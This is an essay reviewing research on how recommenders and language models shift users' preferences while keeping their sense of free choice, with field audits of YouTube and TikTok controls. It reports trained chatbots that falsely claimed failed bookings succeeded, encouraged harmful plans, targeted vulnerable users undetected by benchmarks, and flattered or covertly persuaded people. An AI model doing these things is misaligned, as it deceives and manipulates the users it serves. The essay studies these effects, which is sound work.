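In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a related simulation to measure how far a recommender shifts its users' tastes. They represent each user's taste as a point on a circle. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, much like Elster's fox. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement from users who end up there.

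The researchers then valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
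| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, and it shifted its users' tastes so far that the items they chose had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The short-horizon one shifted tastes in the same direction but less, so shortening the horizon reduced the problem without eliminating it. The third recommender was also rewarded for items that scored well by the other two sets of tastes. It lost about 30 percent of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, but a company with an engagement goal would notice a loss of that size.

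Both recommenders learned to shift users' preferences, but neither learned to preserve the appearance of choice. Training gave them no incentive to do so because the simulated users couldn't leave, like the captive users in the toy model of the three policies.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

Besides selecting items from a list, a language model can flatter people, argue with them or lie about what it has done. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed training experiment of this kind. It examines what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down instead of on ratings from paid reviewers.

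They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, and a second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle. They did this in four settings:

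| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of an error | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

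The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models.

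#### Finding the users who can be manipulated

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a chatbot higher for telling them a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model, which could read notes on each user's background and character, learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 percent and appropriate advice to everyone else.

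The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent, which might seem to make them too easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced these descriptions with arbitrary ones, in which vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened the conversation identically, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

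The share of vulnerable users matters much more when the model can't identify them. If half of all users reward a harmful reply and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, the reply raises the average rating whenever the rating gained from one user exceeds the rating lost from another. If only 2 percent reward it, the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. Targeting a tiny minority therefore depends on some information about who they are, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations will often have it. Ratings from paid reviewers carry less of this risk, because a model usually has no information about the person rating it.

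Targeting vulnerable users also makes the harm hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour.

#### Remedies that changed the form of the manipulation

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

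The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it had an unexpected effect in the booking setting, where the booking tool always failed and users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. Without the filter, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. With it, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

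Of these experiments, the booking setting comes closest to a learned placebo button. The user makes a choice that has no effect, and the model has learned to tell her that it worked. She has no effective control, but her autonomy appears intact until she reaches the airport. The filtered model instead influences her preferences, and if she decides to stay at home, she never finds out that she couldn't have gone.

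The researchers, not the model, took away the user's control by breaking the booking tool. The model learned only to hide the failure. Its score didn't depend on how free the user felt, since she was rating a conversation that seemed to have got her a ticket. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce a false report that a person's choice took effect. It leaves open whether a system with a working tool would learn to disconnect it.

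The other settings resemble the placebo button less. In the therapist setting, users already wanted to drink or gamble, and the model approved. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, to distinguish it from changing people in deeper and more lasting ways. In the risky-action setting, the model did steer users, because they were undecided and it made them more likely to go ahead.

The researchers also let one trained model reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive her for her supposed benefit. These justifications may not show what the model intended, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. The researchers conclude only that training had shifted the reasoning towards whatever earned high ratings.

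### Successors in 2025 and 2026

This work is now two years old, and the models it used are small by current standards. The practice it warned about drew wide attention in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, published that year, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. In the social media simulation, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Misbehaviour increased even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. This extends the earlier result from private conversations to competition for an audience, but the audience was again simulated.

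*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested existing models on people in the United States, Britain and India, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. It measured how often a model used manipulative techniques separately from whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Measuring these separately would be useful in training experiments too, where more flattery could otherwise be mistaken for more influence. But the study didn't train any models on people's reactions, so it can't show what such training would produce.

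### Do simulated users build in the result?

A sceptic could say that these experiments only reproduce their designers' assumptions, because the simulated users respond to manipulation as they were programmed to. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a rule makes left-wing users move left when they see right-wing posts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and Williams and colleagues concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic.

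That seems too harsh, because the assumptions are about the users, not what the system does to them. Nobody programmed the recommender to test its users, polarise them and then satisfy them. Mitelut and colleagues, by contrast, wrote the nudge into their simulated AI. The sceptic is right, though, that we can learn little about real feeds from the size of these effects.

Williams and colleagues also reply that their simulated users need to resemble only a few real ones. If a model can single out 2 percent of users, it doesn't matter that the other 98 percent would object. They add that real people give unreliable ratings because they like agreement, rate a conversation before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from the same year supports this. After training on human feedback, language models became better at persuading human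 evaluators that wrong answers were right.

The most direct way to answer the objection is to train a system on simulated people and then test it on real ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, an AI system called the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It was trained to make people prefer one of the squares, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

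The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network, and had the adversary play against 157 new people.

The trained adversary tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was about to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square and so would never see them. Real people chose the target 70 percent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. Simulated players had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so about three-quarters of the bias over an even split carried over to real people.

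This is good evidence that a system can learn from a model of people how to steer them, if the model is based on data about how people behave. But the stakes were tiny, and a habit of clicking on one square is very different from a political opinion or a career.

The players had a real choice on every turn. Both squares were always available, and each gave whatever reward the adversary had assigned to it before the player chose. A different choice could have changed the result of any single turn, yet over the whole game the adversary steered most players toward its target. The rules of the task guaranteed the players' choice, so the experiment can't show whether the adversary would have learned to preserve that choice if it had been able to remove it.

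### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured whether a system learns to preserve users' feeling of free choice. Users of the simulated news site could leave only out of boredom with the articles. Williams and colleagues' simulated users could end some conversations early, but the simulation never made them do so because they felt pushed. A system would have gained nothing by protecting users' sense of freedom, so the fact that none learned to do so is not evidence that systems wouldn't learn it elsewhere.

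A suitable experiment would need simulated users who become more likely to quit as their sense of freedom falls. That sense would rise when a user sees a control or gets a confirmation, and fall when she meets open pressure or notices that the system has ignored her. If she asked for fewer diet videos, the system could comply, refuse openly, claim to comply while changing nothing, or comply for a week and then gradually show more again. Its score would be total viewing time over many sessions.

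The researchers could measure effective control by running each simulated user twice, with and without the request, and comparing the two feeds on day 3 and day 30. To find out why the system pretends, if it does, they could use Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition and retrain the system on users who have the same feelings but never leave because of them. If the pretence then disappears, the system probably learned it because pretending kept users from leaving.

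Researchers could also vary how likely users are to discover a pretence. If the toy model is right, a trained system should switch from pretending to comply to actually complying once discovery becomes likely enough. If it kept pretending well past that point, the training would have missed the better policy.

One practical obstacle is the length of the experiment. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. In the toy model, real choice takes longer to pay off than apparent choice, so a short experiment could find that systems learn to pretend when they would have learned to comply in a longer one.

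The sceptic's objection would apply here too. If the researchers decided for themselves how quickly simulated users leave when they feel pushed, they would largely have decided what the system learns. They would do better to fit the simulated users to records of real people and then test the trained system on new people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. To do that, they would need to know how strongly people react to losing a choice and how easily a false choice satisfies them.

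## Experiments on how the feeling of choice affects people

The toy model of the three feeds assumed that far more users leave when they are openly steered than when they feel free to choose. A system gains by protecting people's sense of freedom only if losing it changes what they do. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly in experiments without AI.

### Taking a freedom away and pointing one out

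According to Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), people who lose a freedom, or expect to lose it, may respond by doing the forbidden thing, getting angry with whoever forbade it, or wanting it more. In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues asked students to rate several records and promised they could choose one to keep the next day. When the students came back, the experimenters told them that the record they had ranked third was missing from the shipment. On average, the students now liked it more than before. Michael Mazis found a similar effect outside the laboratory after Miami banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s. Shoppers there rated the banned detergents as more effective than did shoppers in Tampa, where they were still on sale.

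People feel reactance only over a freedom they believe they had. A user whose "show me less" button disappears therefore has more cause for it than a user who never had the button.

People also seem to accept a restriction more readily when it looks final. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told participants about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the change was certain were more favourable to it than people who had read nothing about a decision, while those who read that it would probably happen, but might not, were less favourable. This weakens the argument that a goal of stability favours pretending to offer a choice, since a government that could make its restrictions look final might win acceptance without the pretence.

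Other researchers have instead reminded people that they are free. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual (2000) had someone ask strangers in France for bus money. Ten percent gave money when simply asked, compared with 47.5 percent when the person added that they were free to accept or refuse. The phrase changed only the strangers' apparent autonomy, because they could have refused in either case.

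Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of this technique combined 42 studies with more than 22,000 participants. Reminding people that they could refuse generally made them more likely to agree, whether the request was selfish or charitable. The effect was weaker but still present when requests weren't made face to face, as is usual with software.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, much of the research came from Guéguen, Pascual and their collaborators, and in 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers publicly questioned the data in several of Guéguen's papers on other topics, at least one of which a journal later retracted. However, Sally Farley and colleagues (2019), working independently, also found that the phrase increased compliance in two field experiments. Second, experimenters who stop people in the street record whether they comply but seldom how free they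 feel, so the phrase may work partly because it is polite.

Recommendations can provoke reactance too. In four experiments, Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann (2004) gave people unsolicited expert advice that contradicted their first impression of a product. Some of them moved towards the option the expert had warned against. A recommender that promotes items too insistently could lose clicks this way, and so might a companion app that sends users pleas not to log off.

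### Small controls and fake ones

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) studied how much control people need before they will accept a machine's judgement. Participants predicted how well students had done on a standardised test, with money at stake, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew made mistakes. About a third chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

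In a second experiment, the researchers varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Around 70 percent of participants chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by ten points, five or only two, compared with just under half of those who could not move them at all. People wanted some control but didn't seem to care much about the amount. They also made better forecasts when they used the model, so in this case giving them a little control helped them.

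Zulia Gubaydullina and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison and got the same result for people who could adjust the algorithm's output. Letting people influence the algorithm's input had a much smaller effect. A user may therefore value a slider that visibly changes her feed more than a questionnaire about her interests, even if the questionnaire changes the feed more.

If this carried over to feeds, a button that reduced diet videos by two percentage points might retain users almost as well as one that reduced them by 25. The first button would work, but it would give users very little effective control. But the forecasters didn't strongly want a particular forecast, whereas someone who wants to stop seeing diet videos has a fairly clear idea of what the button should do. She would probably notice if it only cut them from 30 percent of her feed to 28.

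In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested placebo controls on an experimental social media feed. Some of the control settings worked, while others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. This benefits a system with fake controls, because users who think they chose the wrong setting haven't realised that the controls don't work.

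However, when the same researchers asked people about the feeds they normally used, they found that using the available controls had little effect on satisfaction. People often relied on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. A new control in an experiment may please people more than an old one in a settings menu.

Some evidence also contradicts the wider idea that choosing makes people feel in control of things they can't affect. The idea goes back to Ellen Langer (1975), who sold lottery tickets to office workers and later asked how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had been handed one. Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons (2021) re-examined the idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people expect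 a better result unless it actually made one more likely.

These findings may be compatible. The odds in a lottery are easy to understand, but a user can hardly tell what her feed would have contained under another setting. A placebo control probably works only where users have this much trouble checking what a setting does, as they do in most ranked feeds.

Real choice can also reduce performance on a task. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI system restricted users' options to different degrees. Having a choice made people feel more autonomous and find the task more meaningful, and both effects grew over time. But their decisions were more accurate when the system took the choice away, because its advice was very accurate. In a case like this, a system scored only on accuracy would gain by removing the choice, while one scored on whether people were still willing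 to do the work a year later might gain by leaving it.

### Steered choices that feel like one's own

Magicians have long used techniques called forces to get a spectator to pick a particular card while the choice still feels free. Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn have tested several of them. In the Position Force, the performer lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. The third card from the spectator's left is the easiest to reach, and 52 percent of participants chose it, about twice the rate expected by chance. They felt as free as people who chose another card and underestimated how many others would choose the same one. The force worked less well when the performer reminded people that they were making a decision.

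A subtler technique uses speech and gestures to suggest a card without naming it. In a 2020 study, Pailhès and Kuhn used it to suggest the three of diamonds, and about 18 percent of participants thought of that card, from a deck of 52. They typically reported feeling free, and even those influenced by the hints could rarely say why they had picked it.

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) explains how people can feel free in these cases by distinguishing between a person's sense of having authored the decision, the action and the outcome. Someone who picks up an object because an experimenter told her to may feel that she controlled the movement and its result, but not that she made the decision. Different forces interfere at different points, and each leaves the spectator something she really did herself.

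| What the force interferes with | Magician's example | What the spectator still does herself |
|---|---|---|
| How she decides | One card is easier to reach | Compares the cards and picks one |
| Whether her action affects the outcome | The place where she cuts the deck has no effect on the card revealed | Decides where to cut, and cuts |
| What her response means | The performer decides afterwards whether pointing at a card keeps or discards it | Points at a card |

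The placebo button belongs in the second row because the user still decides and acts, but neither affects the outcome. A career adviser that controls the accountant's reading list belongs in the first, because she still weighs her options and makes up her mind. The case in the third row could plausibly arise in conversation. A travel assistant could ask which of two hotels appeals to you, book the sponsored one if you name it, and otherwise promise to keep your answer as a backup.

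Toida's analysis is theoretical and reports no new experiment. Its main practical use may be to show what a questionnaire can miss. A person can sincerely agree with "I decided" and "I could have chosen something else" even when "nobody guided me" is false. According to Toida, Wen and colleagues (2026) built forcing techniques into an AI system that guided a conversation towards a preset target, and participants still reported relatively high agency.

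Card tricks are limited evidence because hardly anyone cares which card they get, whereas people care more about their opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested ways to continue their text, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

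People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. These shifts in opinion were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small.

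Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. The assistant had the most influence on people who hurried, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Few of them noticed the influence. Thirty percent of the people whose view the assistant contradicted said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 percent of those it agreed with.

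*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why help from an opinionated AI writing assistant feels harmless. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they chose from. Each acceptance was a real decision, and a writer who reviewed her choices would find nothing to object to. To notice the filtering, she would have to think of the arguments that the assistant never suggested.

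Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in two larger, preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, although most were unaware of its bias. The topics were more contentious and included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported when the work appeared in a journal in March 2026.

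The researchers also found that neither warning people beforehand that the assistant was biased nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. This surprised them because such warnings do help against misinformation, Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. If this result generalises, telling people about an influence protects them only weakly. The result also suggests that an optimiser may have less reason to hide its influence than one would expect.

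### Chatbots that steer

In a conversation, a system can respond to a person's doubts as they come up. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical dilemmas about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics.

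In the financial dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases after talking to the agent with the hidden incentive, compared with 28 percent for the helpful agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 percent.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful, though that doesn't show how free they felt.

Giving the agent a list of tactics made it no more effective overall, but it made people more suspicious. When the researchers invited general feedback on the financial dilemmas, 29 percent of those who had talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 percent for the agent without them. An optimiser that lost users when they grew suspicious would therefore have an incentive to avoid standard manipulation tactics and rely on selective advice.

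*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. It also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A flattering model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

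A chatbot that agrees with a person is close to ideal for an engagement goal, because it changes her behaviour without making her feel any pressure she could react against. However, Cheng and colleagues measured whether people were willing to use the chatbot again, not whether they did.

People may feel in charge even when a chatbot is leading. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had chatted with a bot called Day, which some felt was pushing the conversation forward. Eleven had tested what it could do. One told it "I love you" to see how it would respond, and another said, "I felt like I controlled the conversation". Testing a system's limits is a sensible way to find out how much control you have, but it also prolongs the conversation.

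The best evidence on whether people mind being steered comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a chatbot's success in selling them could not be due to their quality.

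| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias and identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

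(The last column is an average accuracy score that counts people who noticed no bias as zero.)

Warning people and labelling the books made no significant difference to what they chose. However, the chatbot that hid its purpose sold a third fewer sponsored books than the one that only tried to persuade, so a system scored on that day's sales would have done best by not hiding anything. None of these chatbots restricted anyone's options, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond if one refused to show them other books.

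Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Roughly 35 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, but barely changed among those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. If so, it was mild, because about six in seven of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

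This suggests correcting the toy model's assumption that everyone who discovers the pretence leaves. Under that assumption, apparent choice stopped being worthwhile once about 3.2 percent of users discovered the pretence in each period. If only one in seven of them left and the others carried on as before, the threshold would be about 22 percent, and pretending would be worthwhile in many more situations. The bookshop experiment can't give a reliable figure for how many would leave, since giving up a book for a dollar is not much like leaving a service, and learning that a chatbot had favoured some books is milder than learning that a button was fake. But the model's result depends heavily on discovery driving people away, and someone should test that assumption.

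### Out-arguing people openly

The strongest persuasion result so far involved no false choices. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on British policy with 4,055 people. Participants held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader, or chatted with an AI about something neutral for comparison. The human persuaders included debating champions who had researched the topics in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

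The AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive only when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages.

The unrestricted AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. People were poor at telling whether the claims were true, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they suspected their partner of making things up.

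Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could argue back or leave after two exchanges, although nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. A system optimised to change opinions might therefore not need placebo controls, because people will listen to a long list of reasons and still make up their own minds. Jones and Bergen contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and sound argument. A rapid stream of claims that the listener can't check falls between the two. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants how free they felt, so their results can't show whether a sense of freedom made the arguments more effective.

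### Months later, and with more at stake

Systems can thus shift people's choices while leaving their sense of freedom largely intact, and that sense often makes people more willing to comply. Most of the evidence covers a single session. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. In the conversations whose participants they could re-survey, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

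A small lasting effect from one conversation of about 14 minutes is notable, and a system that talks to someone every day doesn't need the effect of each conversation to last. Repetition might build up the effect, or people might get used to the system and discount what it tells them. Nobody has yet followed people through months of steering while measuring how free they feel, and the choice between preserving real control and preserving only its appearance depends on how free they feel over that time. Reactance could build slowly as people notice one small pressure after another, and a one-hour experiment would miss it.

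The stakes have mostly been low as well. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral, and people who had talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

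*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) studied choices closer to major life decisions. Participants facing a real dilemma met an AI-generated version of their future self who had taken one of the paths. Seeing only one such future roughly doubled the rate at which people shifted towards it, compared with a control group, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much agency they reported. People who started with a strong sense of agency were, if anything, more open to changing their minds. Feeling in control may therefore offer little protection against this kind of influence.

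It is unclear whether people would be harder to steer over a mortgage or a marriage than over an e-book. They have more reason to ask friends and check facts, which would make them more likely to discover a pretence. But they may also be more anxious and less experienced, and so more inclined to trust whoever sounds sure. Sabour and colleagues found that people kept a good initial choice in 30 percent of the emotional cases and 13 percent of the financial ones, so the kind of decision seems to matter. However, participants had no money or relationship at risk in either kind of case.

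## What deployed systems do with users' choices

Deployed systems interact with the same people for months, and those people's opinions, friendships and incomes are at stake. But outsiders can rarely see what objective a company trained its system on, so most field studies can show how a system behaves but not why. A few also give evidence about incentives, and hardly any reveal what anyone intended.

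### Telling YouTube to stop

YouTube users who don't want a recommendation can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. Two studies of these controls seem to disagree. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, published in 2022, concluded that none of them works well. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found that "Not interested" removed most of the unwanted videos from the homepage.

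In a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. For some volunteers, chosen at random, the button sent YouTube one of the four signals above. For others it was a placebo that sent nothing, which let Mozilla estimate what YouTube would have recommended without any feedback. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 videos that volunteers had rejected with videos that YouTube recommended later, one pair at a time. They counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

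Liu and colleagues used 139 automated accounts instead of people. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the American political right, and then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations using a single method. The researchers recorded the topic's share of the top ten recommendations before and after.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
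|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies found nearly the same results for "Don't recommend channel" but very different results for "Not interested", which did best in one study and worst in the other.

Repetition probably explains much of this. The automated accounts only rejected a single topic, repeatedly, whereas volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and kept watching other things. A single rejection doesn't make clear whether a viewer objects to the video, the topic or the presenter, but dozens of rejections on the same topic leave little doubt. "Don't recommend channel" is much less ambiguous, which may be why it worked about as well for volunteers as for automated accounts. Liu and colleagues point out that volunteers could also have weakened the effect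 of their rejections by watching similar videos later.

The studies also measured recommendations in different places. The percentages from Liu and colleagues are for the homepage. None of their methods significantly reduced recommendations on the topic in the sidebar beside a playing video. Mozilla counted recommendations in both places, and its detailed report on the experiment, *Meager and inadequate*, also found that the controls had less effect in the sidebar than on the homepage.

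Finally, the automated accounts finished within six hours, while Mozilla followed its volunteers for weeks. Mozilla found no significant change in the controls' effect between the first week after a rejection and later periods. One volunteer still complained that "eventually it always comes back", and Mozilla gives the example of a user who rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough and was still getting similar medical horror stories three months later. Unwanted videos kept appearing because the controls had removed so few of them to begin with, but a user who notices each return can easily think the button's effect has faded.

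The 88 percent figure is less precise than it looks because it comes from five accounts per topic. "Not interested" cut antitheist videos from 42 to 2 percent of the homepage, but cut videos from the political left only from 28 to 10 percent. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American YouTube users, and those who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested". This matches Mozilla's ranking but not the results from the automated accounts.

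YouTube's controls seem to give considerable effective control over the homepage to people who use them persistently, but little to anyone else. Many people don't get even that, since 44 percent of the surveyed users didn't know that "Not interested" existed. The experiment on these controls is evidence about behaviour, so it can't establish Mozilla's further suggestion that YouTube isn't really interested in what its users want.

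### TikTok after a change of heart

A newer audit comes closer to measuring effective control. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran TikTok on simulated phones and gave an account a viewing history that showed interest in a topic. They then copied that history to new accounts by replaying the data the app sends to TikTok's servers. The new accounts started with equally personalised feeds, so the researchers could use each one differently and compare the results.

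The test began with cooking. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 percent of what was shown to copied accounts that kept watching cooking videos, and 16 percent for those that skipped them. For copies that marked them "Not Interested", the share was 4.75 percent, statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no known interests. These copies played each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the signal from watching.

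In the main experiment, the researchers ran the procedure 15 times, with cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. In 5 of the 15 runs, an account that had used "Not Interested" then got significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept rejecting it. For accounts that had only skipped videos, this happened in 11 runs.

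This resembles the unplanned version of the fading button. But these accounts watched every video on the topic that they came across, and a feed that ignored this viewing would also be ignoring a choice. Someone struggling to give up betting and someone who has rediscovered cooking can leave identical records. The last phase also had no comparison account that had watched the topic throughout and never rejected it, so it is impossible to say how much effect the earlier presses still had.

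People who use these feeds report mixed results from the controls. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), "Not interested" was the most common form of explicit feedback, but some participants found that platforms responded slowly or not at all. One participant thought that pressing it repeatedly made the feed more varied and encouraged people to spend more time there, so a working button can also serve an engagement goal. Turning off personalisation altogether was the strongest control participants mentioned, but it made the feed so much less relevant that people eventually turned personalisation back on. A platform can therefore offer that control with little risk to engagement.

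Results like these may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. The TikTok experiment used accounts with a single interest, so the researchers don't claim that ordinary users would get the same results.

### Anger that nobody planned

Controls only adjust a feed that already ranks posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied what Twitter's engagement-based ranking favoured in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list they came from.

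The algorithm showed participants tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24) than their choice of accounts alone would have produced. Reading these tweets made participants feel worse about their political opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked.

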